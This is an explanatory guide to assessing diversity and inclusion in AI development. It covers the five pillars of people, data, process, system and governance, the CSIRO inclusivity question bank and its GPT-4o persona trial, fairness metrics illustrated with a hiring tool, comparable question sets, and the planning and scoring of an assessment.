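# Assessing diversity and inclusion in AI development across people, data, process, system and governance

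## What diversity and inclusion mean in AI development

Diversity and inclusion in artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of research and practice concerned with who builds AI systems, whom their data represents and who has a say in their use. An AI system here is software that typically learns patterns from large sets of past records and uses them to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Banks use such systems to rate borrowers and employers use them to sort job applications, so people can miss out on a loan or a job if a system works badly for their group. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025), in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, cite an analysis of AI incident databases in which nearly half of the incidents related to discrimination by race, gender or age.

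Assessing a system for diversity and inclusion means asking the people responsible for it structured questions and checking their answers against documents, records and test results. For example, an employer might build a tool that scores job applications, train it on its own past hiring decisions, and show recruiters only the applicants with the highest scores. An assessor would need to define "inclusive" before judging whether this tool is inclusive.

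### The definition

In *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter from the Australian research group CSIRO's Data61, Zowghi and da Rimini (2023) define diversity and inclusion in AI as bringing people with different attributes and outlooks into the data, development process, system and governance. They call these four areas and the people themselves the five pillars of AI development. The pillars and the setting in which the system will run, such as recruitment or medicine, form what they call the AI ecosystem.

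Zowghi and da Rimini define diversity as the representation of people's differing attributes in a group or society, and inclusion as proactively involving and representing "the most relevant humans". Their chapter and CSIRO's current guidelines page both describe these humans as people who are affected by the ecosystem "and" have an effect on it. Read strictly, that would exclude a rejected job applicant, who has no influence over the hiring tool. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that Zowghi and da Rimini want both kinds of people involved, so the sensible reading is "or". Inclusion then means actively involving the people who affect an AI system or are affected by it, across their differences.

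The phrase "most relevant" is harder to fix because somebody has to decide who is relevant, and a project team that decides alone can exclude its most likely critics. It helps to define affected people broadly, as everyone a system's outputs reach, whether or not they use the system or were consulted about it. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the category about as broadly, including people whom a system affects only indirectly and people who never interact with it. Recruiters use the hiring tool, but the affected people include the applicants, most of whom will never see it.

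### Diversity without inclusion

Chi, Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics*, distinguish diversity, which concerns which groups are present, from inclusion, which concerns whether their members take part in key decisions. Suppose the employer's team has four women and four men, aged 24 to 61, from five ethnic backgrounds, and one member is blind. Two senior engineers decided what the tool should predict, picked the training records and fixed the cut-off score before the other six arrived, and the six now write code to that specification. The team is diverse but not inclusive, because most of its members had no part in those decisions.

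The reverse can also happen. A team of five men in their thirties with the same degree could pay a panel of older applicants, disabled applicants and recent migrants to help set the criteria, and give that panel the power to hold back a release. The team would have little diversity, but its process would include people the tool affects.

Accurate headcounts can still be misleading. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) studied natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint searched the field's main paper archive for 15 topic keywords, took the top 50 authors for each, and identified their gender from the pronouns in profiles and biographies. Women made up 34% of the leading authors on the three fairness-related topics, but 18% on the other twelve, which cover core technical subjects such as machine translation and speech recognition.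 The pooled figure for all 750 authors, about 21%, hides this difference. Some of the gap is probably due to choice, as Tint acknowledges, since people harmed by exclusion have more reason to study it. The figures also cover only where women work, not who makes the decisions there. They still give good reason to distrust a single percentage for a whole organisation, because an employer could report a balanced AI department even if all the women in it worked on policy and none built models.

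### Which differences count

Any group of people differs in something, so the definition needs a list of attributes, which Zowghi and da Rimini take from law. Some come from Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty: race, sex, colour, religion, language, political and other opinions, social or national origin, birth and property. The article's list is open-ended. Its text, as reproduced in Huang (2023), *Article 26, International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, and ends with "other status". Zowghi and da Rimini add age, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity, intersex status, ethnic origin, immigrant status, neurodiversity and criminal record from Australian federal law. Intersections of any of these attributes also count.

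A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination, but the chapter's list is wider. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Quick guide to discrimination law*, federal law does not make discrimination over religion or a criminal record unlawful, although Tasmania and the Northern Territory forbid discrimination over a criminal record. The Commission can investigate employment complaints on either ground and try to settle them, but this is much weaker than a ban. An assessor should therefore keep two lists, one of attributes that matter for inclusion and a shorter one of attributes that carry legal liability where the system operates.

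The law restricts both direct and indirect discrimination, and a hiring tool can involve either. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, such as when an employer passes over an older applicant because they assume older people are uncomfortable with new technology. Indirect discrimination is imposing an unreasonable rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages people who share a characteristic. The Commission's examples of application processes that may disadvantage people include an online-only form, which could deter applicants with certain disabilities.

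An intersectional group consists of people who share two or more attributes, such as older women. Anti-discrimination law has mostly added protected attributes one at a time. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Free and Equal* (2019) dates Australia's federal protections to 1975 for race, 1984 for sex, 1992 for disability, 2004 for age and 2013 for sexual orientation, gender identity and intersex status, and criticises lawmakers for adding each without considering how they intersect. In California, however, Sahouria and Sison report in *Senate Bill 1137* that a law signed in September 2024 makes clear that the state's discrimination bans cover combinations of protected traits. Manatt's *California Employers Face New Employment Laws* quotes the bill's example, the discrimination that Black women face as compared with Black men and White women.

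### The five pillars

The first pillar is people, which Zowghi and da Rimini call "humans". They divide it into those who will receive or use the system and those who design, develop and deploy it, and they want both groups active at every decision point. An assessor would ask which applicants, or organisations that speak for applicants, helped decide what the tool should reward.

The data pillar covers what information a team collects and labels, how it does so, who does the work and whom the data is for. A system often fails on people its training records leave out, and the employer's past hires may include very few people over 55. Assessing this pillar therefore means checking whether the training records reflect the range of people who will apply.

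Process means the work of making the system, which has three phases. Before development, someone frames the problem and identifies who has a stake in it. During development, the team prepares data, then builds and tests the model. Afterwards, the organisation deploys, monitors and changes the system. An assessor might ask whether the team considered, at the design stage, how a gain in accuracy might harm particular groups of applicants.

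The system pillar covers the product and how it behaves in use. A tool that did well on tidy historical files may do badly on real applications with gaps and foreign qualifications. Among other questions, Shams and colleagues ask whether the model's specification records which sources of bias the team identified and how it identified them.

Governance is the set of structures, rules and risk procedures that keep a system within the law and an organisation's own principles. It can apply to a team, a company or a whole industry. One governance question is whether the employer has a protocol for updating the tool when discrimination law changes.

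Shams and colleagues acknowledge that the pillars overlap. They class a question about publishing summaries of training data under both data and governance, and a question about an interface may belong under people in one project and under system in another. The pillars are most useful for preventing gaps in an assessment, since a team of engineers working without them will tend to examine data and models. *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All* (2023), a literature review built on the same five pillars, found a gap in research too, with only a small number of studies on governance, probably because principles and standards take long-term planning.

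### How this differs from measuring fairness

Many organisations already test their systems for fairness and may assume that this covers inclusion. In these tests, experts usually choose the protected attributes, then a metric, then a threshold for how much unfairness to accept, as Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. *I think this is fair* (2025) puts the number of proposed fairness metrics at 109, with more than 20 in wide use.

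Group metrics compare outcomes between groups. The best known, demographic parity, requires every group to receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. For the hiring tool, that rate is the selection rate, the share of a group that reaches the shortlist. Analysts often divide the lower rate by the higher and accept a ratio of at least 0.8; another convention allows a gap of up to ten percentage points. Individual metrics measure whether similar people receive similar results, and are harder to apply because someone must first define "similar".

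Suppose 400 people apply, 100 from each of four groups:

| Applicants | Shortlisted out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Younger men | 22 |
| Older men | 30 |
| Younger women | 30 |
| Older women | 12 |

The selection rate is 26% for men and 21% for women, a ratio of 0.81. The rates for younger and older applicants are also 26% and 21%. The tool passes for both sex and age under either convention, yet older women are shortlisted at less than half the rate of older men or younger women. A fairness metric can reveal this gap, but only if someone thinks to measure older women as a separate group. Who takes part in choosing the groups to measure is a question of inclusion.

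A selection rate also leaves out people who never submitted an application. If the online form doesn't work with a blind applicant's screen reader, that person isn't counted, and the rate for disabled applicants may look healthy because it excludes those with the worst experience. Involving blind applicants in the design would reveal the fault.

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when the people affected by a model choose how to measure its fairness. In sessions of about 95 minutes, 18 people without AI training turned their own ideas of fairness into criteria that a computer could check on a credit-rating model. One participant wanted to know how often the model gave a good rating to foreign workers who had paid late in the past but were in fact good risks. Researchers using that dataset normally look at age, gender and foreign-worker status, and would have no reason to single out this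 group. Participants also wrote rules about procedure, such as that gender must not contribute to the score. The study was small and recruited through one university's channels, and researchers were available to help with the formulas. It is decent evidence that lay people can produce usable criteria that experts would miss, but it doesn't show that lenders who adopt those criteria treat borrowers better.

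Some fairness research examines procedural fairness, or how a system reaches its decisions, though there are no standard metrics for it. This work mostly looks at which features a model uses. Diversity and inclusion also concern who made the earlier decision to build a model.

### Leaving out equity and fairness

Zowghi and da Rimini deliberately exclude equity and AI fairness from their chapter. Chi and colleagues describe equity as the absence of systemic disparities between groups. Zowghi and da Rimini say they left out both topics for simplicity and because others have already written so much on fairness and bias. Their conclusion gives a stronger reason, which is that diversity and inclusion should not be reduced to one of the practices that people assume "fairness" already covers.

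Leaving outcomes out of the definition lets an assessor examine diversity and inclusion on their own terms, so a good parity ratio cannot excuse a team that consulted nobody. But it also leaves the assessor without a standard for results. An employer could involve applicants at every stage, document it all, and still release a tool that turns away older women, and this would not count as a failure under the definition of inclusion. The chapter does not fully keep to this boundary, since it names equity for all as an aim of the people pillar and its guidelines call for fairness analysis throughout development. Shams and colleagues later added 15 questions on bias and fairness from an earlier responsible-AI question bank. In practice, an assessor will therefore need outcome measures even though the definition leaves them out.

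Other bodies group these concepts differently. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists diversity and inclusiveness as a value, and fairness and non-discrimination as a separate principle. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act treats diversity, non-discrimination and fairness as a single principle. The Act has weaker provisions on participation than on discrimination, which other laws already prohibit. Article 95 leaves diverse development teams and stakeholder involvement to voluntary codes of conduct. In the United States, the terms themselves are in dispute. NIST now prefaces its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) with a notice that the White House tasked it in July 2025 with removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

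The choice of words also affects how companies work. Chi and colleagues read 46 public documents on AI ethics from Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The companies replaced equity with fairness and concentrated on concerns such as dataset diversity, which gave engineers something they could act on. But this also drew the work away from civil rights and left customers to decide whom diversity and inclusion should protect. Zowghi and da Rimini partly avoid this problem by tying their attributes to human rights law. However, their definition also includes diverse "perspectives", which is a weakness because a team of near-identical people can always claim to think differently from one another. An assessor would therefore do well to ask about attributes first.

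### The order of an assessment

An assessor first chooses questions, for instance from the bank of 253 that Shams and colleagues compiled, because many questions apply only to some systems. Before collecting any responses, the assessor decides who will answer, what evidence will count and how to score the answers, so that nobody can adjust the scoring afterward to fit them. The assessor then examines people, data, process, system and governance in turn, and judges the result last because answers under one pillar often depend on another. For example, a policy of yearly tests by age means little if the employer has no record of applicants' ages.

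## Choosing a set of questions

An employer that writes its own questions about a hiring tool will probably ask only about problems its staff already worry about. Starting from a published set reduces this risk, although every set misses some problems. The most detailed set on diversity and inclusion is the bank of 253 questions by Shams and colleagues, who knew of no earlier tool for assessing how inclusive an AI system is.

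### How the question bank grew

The question bank began with the guidelines in Zowghi and da Rimini's 2023 chapter. Shams and colleagues count 46 guidelines, although the chapter lists 47. They wrote 128 questions by hand for the first version. They say they typically wrote four to ten per guideline, but even four per guideline would make 184.

For the second version, they used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it the title and description of one guideline at a time and asked for up to five survey questions. The model returned 230 questions, five for each of 46 guidelines, apparently regardless of how much there was to ask about.

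| Version | What the researchers did | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote questions by hand | 128 |
| 2 | Generated a separate set with GPT-4o | 230 |
| 3 | Merged the two sets and removed overlaps | 264 |
| 4 | Adjusted the wording to match 11 updated guidelines | 264 |
| 5 | Cut duplicates and opinion questions | 223 |
| 6 | Added questions based on a literature review | 238 |
| 7 | Added questions from a responsible-AI question bank | 253 |
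| 8 | Reworded seven questions after a simulated user study | 253 |

The literature review behind version 6, by the same three researchers, covers articles from 2017 to 2022. It lists 55 challenges in making AI diverse and inclusive, and 24 in using AI to promote diversity and inclusion. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn these 79 challenges into 395 questions, again five for each, and kept 15. They discarded irrelevant questions and compared the rest with the existing bank, but they do not report how many were irrelevant and how many were duplicates. The small number kept could therefore mean that the bank already covered most of the known problems, or that GPT-4o was a poor source of questions.

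The last 15 additions came from the Responsible AI Question Bank, a broader instrument that other researchers at Data61 had built. Shams and colleagues found 16 questions on bias and fairness among its 245 and dropped one that did not fit.

GPT-4o drafted at least 110 of the 253 questions in the final bank, or 43%, since at most 128 could have come from the handwritten set and 15 came from the responsible-AI bank. The researchers reviewed all the generated questions themselves.

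### What the questions cover

CSIRO's *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026), a public record that accompanies the journal article, divides the final set into 57 questions on people, 53 on data, 92 on process, 23 on system and 28 on governance.

The system pillar seems to have few questions, and some questions about a system's behaviour appear to belong to the process pillar instead. The question numbers that Shams and colleagues cite seem to run in pillar order, so questions 111 to 202 would be the process questions. These include questions on documenting bias in the model's specification, testing in real-world conditions and auditing fairness after release. An assessor who skipped the process pillar to save time would miss all of these.

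Shams and colleagues illustrate their question bank with an invented multinational whose hiring system selects fewer candidates from minority groups than their qualifications would justify. They apply 16 questions, covering the accuracy of demographic data, effects on different groups, records of bias mitigation, realistic testing and later audits. This is a sensible shortlist for tracing a fault after candidates complain. But judging by the numbering, all 16 questions come from the data and process pillars, and none concerns who helped decide what the system should select for.

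The questions also differ in how easily an assessor can check the answers. One is "Does the AI system respect human rights, diversity, and autonomy of individuals?" It combines three issues, and almost any manager would answer yes. By contrast, an assessor can read the model's specification to check whether it records the sources of bias. Where two questions address the same issue, it makes sense to keep the one that an assessor can answer from a document or test result.

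Other questions are more about the organisation than the system, such as whether the organisation works with civil society groups to expand AI education. An assessor who needs a shorter list can cut these first, because the answers would not change the judgement of the system.

### The trial with simulated personas

Shams and colleagues tested the bank on simulated personas, fictional respondents whose answers come from a language model. They asked GPT-4o for a list of AI-related jobs and cut its 25 suggestions to 14 after concluding that some, such as "AI fairness specialist", did not exist in practice. GPT-4o then generated five personas for each job, 70 in all, who varied in age, gender, ethnic background and seniority. Each also had an employer and a personality.

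For every persona, GPT-4o answered five questions about the bank:

1. Which questions are relevant to your role, and why?
2. Which are relevant to your organisation's field, and why?
3. How useful is the bank in helping to create inclusive AI?
4. Do the questions help to educate people about diversity and inclusion in AI?
5. Which questions would you add, remove or change?

The researchers checked the answers for relevance and coherence and then analysed them by hand. For the first question, they counted the relevant questions under each pillar. Six of the 14 roles show how much the counts varied:

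| Simulated role | People | Data | Process | System | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | 14 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Software engineer | 14 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| User experience designer | 15 | 0 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Project manager | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| AI policy advisor | 12 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Risk and compliance officer | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 16 |

Shams and colleagues say that people questions were the most relevant for ten of the 14 roles, though their table supports only nine, including one tie. Answers to the second question shared four themes across industries: diverse data, governance, stakeholder feedback and the way systems interact with society. The third question produced a list of ten benefits, and the researchers concluded from the fourth that the bank was "highly effective" at raising awareness. The fifth led them to reword seven of the bank's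 questions. Elsewhere they say they also removed some questions and added others at this stage, but the total was 253 both before and after.

It is hard to believe that the personas of machine learning engineers, who train and test models, found no system question relevant, while those of user experience designers found 11 relevant. Eight of the 14 roles had a count of zero. Shams and colleagues suggest that people in these roles may care more about a system's wider effects than its inner workings. That explanation fits policy advisors, their example, but not engineers. Perhaps real engineers would also see these questions as someone else's job, which would be a useful finding about the question bank. Or GPT-4o may have matched job titles to topics. It is impossible to tell from the study because no real engineer took part. If an employer used the counts to assign questions, the engineers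 who built its hiring tool would get none from the system pillar.

The design has other weaknesses. GPT-4o had drafted at least 43% of the questions, so the study partly asked a model whether its own wording was clear. The third and fourth questions also invite approval, and the reported answers to them contain no criticism. The study also could not measure whether the bank educates people, because it used personas instead of people. A better test of clarity would give two people the same description of a system and check whether they answer each question the same way.

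All 14 roles are also professional. None of the personas is a job applicant, a borrower or a patient, and the prompt that created them did not mention disability. The question bank on inclusion was therefore tested without even simulated input from the people whom AI systems affect.

### Can a model stand in for people?

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with the people they were imitating. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of their own group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then told four language models to answer as members of each group, and collected 100 responses per group from each source for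 each question.

The models often misportrayed groups, sounding more like outsiders imitating members than like the members themselves. One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The comparisons covered six measures and four models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Online text seldom identifies its author's background, so a model learns about blind people largely from passages that mention blindness, many of them written by sighted people. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view on immigration, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

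The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members of the groups did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three across 100 responses. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which makes it less likely to express views that are uncommon within a group.

Only part of this applies to the question bank. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and found no misportrayal on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. Deciding which questions suit a data engineer is arguably closer to those tasks than to describing life as a blind person. Flattening is the bigger concern because it occurred on every question they tested for it. Asking five data engineers is useful because it shows where they disagree, but five personas from one model may provide little more than one opinion.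 Varying the personas' age and ethnicity may not help much, because in a separate test of how to get varied answers, random personal details, such as owning a cat, usually worked better than demographic labels.

More recent studies also found large gaps between simulated and real participants. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) used GPT-4o, the model behind the bank's personas, to evaluate methods of inferring people's writing preferences. The results differed greatly when the study was repeated with human participants, who did things like settle for text that was good enough. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of where users click first on a screen and found many severe problems, including misleading clicks and misleading reasons for them. Neither study involved questionnaires about inclusion, but both show that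 a model's plausible answers can be a poor guide to how people will use something.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman (2026) separates exploratory research, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests a claim. Simulated answers can be useful for exploration, but they usually lack the statistical guarantees that confirmation requires. Researchers can get closer to those guarantees by also collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones. The persona study has no human answers, so it can suggest which questions to reword, but it cannot support Shams and colleagues' conclusion that it affirms the question bank's "relevance and effectiveness".

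Shams and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They present simulation as a way to find unclear questions before taking up people's time, and accept that it may miss the complexities of real projects. They plan live trials with practitioners, regulators and users, and case studies on subjects such as recruitment. This is a fair defence of the study as a first check, and Wang and colleagues also see a case for simulation in pilot studies. But one precedent that Shams and colleagues cite compared simulated search queries with real users' queries, and they could have made a similar comparison with a handful of engineers.

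### Getting access to the bank

Only a sample of 25 questions is public. CSIRO says anyone who wants the full bank or permission to reuse it must contact Zowghi or Bano. The 2026 record lists 253 questions, the same total as the preprint, and describes the journal article as peer-reviewed. The record contains no results from live projects, so an assessor who requests the bank should also ask whether anyone has tested it in practice and what changed as a result.

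In the preprint, Shams and colleagues said they planned to make the bank open-source and to build a dashboard with a scoring system. In *Inclusive AI Toolkit*, CSIRO describes guidance it is also developing for particular sectors, including healthcare, education and government services.

The restricted access matters most to outsiders. If the employer announced that its hiring tool did well on 40 questions from the bank, a disability organisation with only the public sample could not tell whether the employer had left out the difficult ones.

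### Other sets of questions

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of risks, including privacy, safety and accountability. Lee and colleagues started with 382 questions from five frameworks by public bodies and Microsoft, merged those that overlapped, and later added questions based on the EU AI Act and an international standard for managing AI. The final 245 questions have three levels of detail and suit different people, from executives to developers. Most are yes-or-no questions, which Lee and colleagues warn can encourage box-ticking unless respondents also supply evidence.

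The main advantage of this bank is that its developers tried it with real teams. In 2023 they interviewed members of eight AI projects and used the feedback to improve the questions. They later drew on the bank for a 28-company project on environmental, social and governance risks. They asked only some of the questions each time. The 2023 interviews covered three to five questions for each of eight principles, or 24 to 40 questions, and lasted up to an hour and a half. At that pace, asking all 253 questions in the inclusivity bank would take more than nine hours.

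The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI is a self-assessment for organisations that develop or use AI. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote it, and one of its seven requirements is diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. According to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the group feared that data from an unequal society, used by teams that lack diversity, would worsen existing inequalities. The list therefore calls for diversity and inclusion throughout a system's life and for designs that everyone can use. Another question is whether a team can trace the data behind a particular decision, which would help a rejected applicant who wants an explanation.

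Organisations use both of these instruments to examine themselves. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes the Impact-AI-method, which is designed for outsiders such as researchers, public bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They use it to examine whether an AI project serves the public interest and sustainability. Its 218 questions cover 68 topics, including accessibility, discrimination, complaint channels and whether affected groups helped design the system. Auditors first study public information, request documents and talk to independent experts. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead.

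Auditors can follow up on vague answers during the interviews, and they can also interview people whom the system affects. For the hiring tool, these additional interviews should be compulsory, since two managers cannot describe what applicants experience. The method depends on the project owners' cooperation, and many of its questions concern energy use and finances, which have little to do with inclusion. Züger and colleagues developed it with Greenpeace and another NGO, but had carried out only one test audit, on a project at their own institute.

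At the other extreme, the Australian Disability Network offers three questions that people working on disability inclusion can pass on to colleagues who choose and buy technology. The first is who will use a tool and whether anyone has spoken to them. This question is short enough for any purchasing meeting, but the buyer of a hiring tool should also ask about applicants.

The Australian Government's *Fairness* is another short public set of questions. It includes some on whether an organisation has clearly defined a fair outcome for its use of AI and has a way to measure fairness. Respondents answer yes, no or not applicable and must explain each answer.

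| Question set | Main purpose | Length | Most suitable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity question bank | Diversity and inclusion across five pillars | 253 questions, 25 of them public | Assessor with inside access |
| Responsible AI Question Bank | General AI risk | 245 questions | Risk team within an organisation |
| EU assessment list | General trustworthiness | Seven requirements | Organisation assessing itself |
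| Impact-AI-method | Public interest and sustainability | 218 questions in at least four interviews | NGO, researcher or public body |
| Disability questions | Choosing a product | Three questions | Buyer or disability adviser |

### Which set suits which assessor

An employer that built its own hiring tool should request the inclusivity bank, because it has the records and staff to answer detailed questions. It can then select 30 or 40 questions across all five pillars, favouring those whose answers someone can check. If the same review must also cover privacy and security, the Responsible AI Question Bank is a better base. The employer would need to add questions about who takes part in decisions, since Shams and colleagues found only 16 questions on bias and fairness in that bank.

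A company buying a hiring tool will not be able to answer many questions about how the vendor trained it. Before signing a contract, the company can ask its own staff the disability questions and the government's fairness questions, and send the vendor the relevant questions from the inclusivity bank's public sample. A vendor that cannot answer them before the sale is unlikely to be more forthcoming afterwards.

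For a union or NGO, the Impact-AI-method is the best fit if the employer agrees to take part. The auditors can drop most of the environmental questions and use the time to interview applicants, including some the tool rejected. If the employer refuses, the auditors will have to rely on public documents and applicants' accounts, which reveal little about the data or the model.

Whichever set an assessor chooses, the selected questions are worth trying on an engineer, a recruiter and a recent applicant before the assessment begins. If the three understand a question differently, the assessor should reword it. Trying out the questions is especially important for the inclusivity bank, because its published user study involved no people.

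## Planning the assessment and its scoring

After choosing a set of questions, an assessor has to decide which system they apply to, who will answer them, what will count as evidence and how to add up the answers. These decisions should be recorded in a written plan.

Suppose the employer has used its hiring tool for a year. Of the 2,000 people who applied, 1,600 belong to group A and 400 to group B. Group B could be any group whose treatment concerns the assessor, such as applicants over 55 or members of an ethnic minority.

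### The system and the people it affects

The plan should name one version of the tool and one use, such as shortlisting for office jobs, because the same model can behave differently elsewhere. Zowghi and da Rimini give the example of a medical system trained in large city hospitals. It may not work as intended in small rural hospitals, where staff have different training and the quality of the data they enter varies. Similarly, a tool trained on office hires could misjudge warehouse applicants, so the employer would need to assess it separately before using it for them.

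An assessment also goes out of date. *Systemic Inclusion by Design* (Trinquetel, 2026), a report for the UK's Market Research Society, recommends scoring each AI tool when it is new and again after any significant update. For the hiring tool, a new cut-off score should count as a significant update even if the model stays the same, because it changes who reaches the shortlist.

The next step is to list the people the tool affects. Trinquetel's planning template includes questions about who uses a tool, who is affected later by its outputs, and whether marginalised groups are included in its data, testing and development. The employer's list would include the recruiters and all 2,000 applicants. It should also include people who gave up on the online form, who are not counted in that total. Zowghi and da Rimini recommend consulting people with relevant knowledge who will never use the tool,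 such as regulators and civil society groups. They also recommend assessing unintended effects together with the communities concerned, so a few applicants should see the draft plan while it can still change.

### The harms to look for

Past failures are a good source of harms to investigate. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, examined two public collections of reports, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They developed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks, to judge whether an incident relates to diversity and inclusion.

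| Step | Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the incident affect anyone, directly or indirectly? | Go to step 2 | Not related |
| 2 | Does the account explicitly mention a diversity attribute? | Related | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Does the incident involve bias, unfairness or discrimination? | More information required | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Does the account point to an attribute implicitly, for instance through people's names? | More information required | Not related |

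In 2016, software called Beauty.AI judged an international beauty contest and chose mostly white winners. The account mentions race, so the incident is classified as related at step 2. When the International Baccalaureate replaced its final exams with calculated scores during the Covid-19 pandemic, teachers and students complained of unfairness. The account does not identify a group that lost out, so the assessment of that incident stops at step 3 for lack of information.

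A third example shows a weakness in the tree. A study of surgical robots counted 8,061 malfunctions, including 144 that ended in death. Its summary mentions no attribute, bias or particular group of patients, so the tree classes it as not related. But the summary would look the same if the robots had mostly injured women, so the tree can exclude an incident simply because nobody recorded who was hurt.

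| Collection | Incidents analysed | Related | Not related | More information required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 551 | 189 (34%) | 282 (51%) | 80 (15%) |
| AIAAIC | 310 | 144 (46%) | 116 (37%) | 50 (16%) |

Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025) wrote in their journal abstract that "almost half" of the incidents were related to diversity and inclusion. That fits AIAAIC, where they had analysed only the first 310 of 575 incidents. Across both collections the share is 333 of 861, or 39%, and it would reach 54% only if every unclear case turned out to be related. The question bank's preprint wrongly describes nearly half of all incidents as discrimination by race, gender or age, because the related incidents also involve attributes such as religion and location.

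Race was the most common attribute in both collections, with 78 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 62 in AIAAIC. Gender was second in the AI Incident Database, with 60 incidents, and age was second in AIAAIC, with 40. Socio-economic status and location each appeared in 20 to 26 incidents per collection. An assessor of the hiring tool should therefore look for harm by race, gender and age first, and then check whether the tool picks up social class indirectly, for example through postcode, which Trinquetel warns can stand in for income.

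These counts help set priorities, but a low count is no reason to ignore an attribute. The collections include only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and a rejected applicant rarely learns how a tool scored the application. Shams and colleagues also accept that their tree gives only preliminary insight unless someone analyses the causes.

Assessors can also use the tree for failures that have not happened yet. If the tool marked people down for gaps in their work history and this mostly affected mothers, the harm would count as related at step 2. If a fault deleted 60 applications, the case would look unrelated until someone noticed that all 60 came through the version of the form for screen readers. The assessor then knows to ask for a log of which form each applicant used. Two people should do this exercise separately, because two researchers in the study initially disagreed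 on 26 of the first 100 incidents.

### Which questions apply

A question is applicable if it bears on the system being assessed, and only applicable questions count in the score. For example, one question in the inclusivity bank is about policies for collecting biometric data, such as images of faces and bodies. This question applies if the hiring tool scores video interviews, but if the tool reads only written applications, it would be unfair to count the lack of such a policy as a failure.

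Each excluded answer reduces the number the assessor divides by. Suppose 60 of 100 answers earn credit, for a score of 60%. If the employer then marks ten of the 40 failures as "not applicable", the score rises to 60 out of 90, or 67%, although nothing about the tool has changed. The score would reach 100% if the employer excluded all 40 failures.

The assessor should decide which questions apply before collecting answers and give a written reason for each exclusion. The published result should include the number of excluded questions, as in "60 of 90, with ten excluded".

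"Don't know" is different from "not applicable" and should count as a failure. If the employer never recorded which applicants belong to group B, a question about how the tool treats them still applies, but the employer cannot answer it. The same is true of a buyer whose vendor will not describe the training data.

### Who answers

The table of 14 jobs in the bank's preprint can help with a first draft, but its figures come from simulated personas and it has gaps. Its counts of relevant system questions add up to 20 across all the jobs, while the bank contains 23, so at least three system questions were not counted as relevant to any job. The table also omits recruiters, who know best what happens to a shortlist.

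A more reliable method is to ask who holds the record that would settle a question, and who would notice if the answer were wrong. Here are five questions adapted from the bank:

| Question | Pillar | Who answers | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can applicants easily report harm? | People | Head of recruitment | Recent applicants, including disabled people |
| Do the training records reflect the people who apply? | Data | Data engineer | Analyst with access to applicant records |
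| Does validation deal with wrongly labelled records? | Process | Machine learning engineer | Recruiter who remembers past decisions |
| Does the model's specification list the sources of bias? | System | Machine learning engineer | Engineer from another team |
| Is there a protocol for updating the tool when the law changes? | Governance | Compliance officer | Employment lawyer |

Trinquetel suggests naming, for each task, the people who do the work, one person who signs it off, those the team must consult and those it must inform. The sign-off role matters most in an assessment, because the assessor will probably get a vague answer if a whole department shares responsibility for it.

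It also helps to ask people at different levels about the same subject. Lee and colleagues' Responsible AI Question Bank links broad questions for executives to detailed ones for developers, and uses the combined detailed answers as a "crude metric" for the broad question. If a director says the employer tests its AI for bias but the engineers cannot name a test they have run, the score should be based on the engineers' answer. Only the detailed questions should earn points, because scoring the broad question too would count one activity twice.

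In Lee and colleagues' first trials, one assessor interviewed one to four members of a project while one or two observers sat in. An employer could copy this arrangement and have an observer note which answers came with evidence.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence is a document, record or test result that an assessor can inspect to check an answer. Some kinds are much stronger than others. For example, the bank includes questions on whether a team tests its model in real-world conditions, and the employer could respond in several ways:

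| Level | What the assessor receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "No", "don't know" or no reply | Nobody can say whether a test took place |
| 1 | A bare yes | An engineer says the team tested the tool on real applications |
| 2 | A document | A dated test plan for the current version |
| 3 | A test result | Scores for all 2,000 applications, separated by group, which the assessor can recalculate |

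A document is better evidence than a yes answer alone because it commits the employer to something specific, but a plan does not prove that anyone carried it out. Test results can also be poor evidence if they come from an old version of the system or include too few people from group B.

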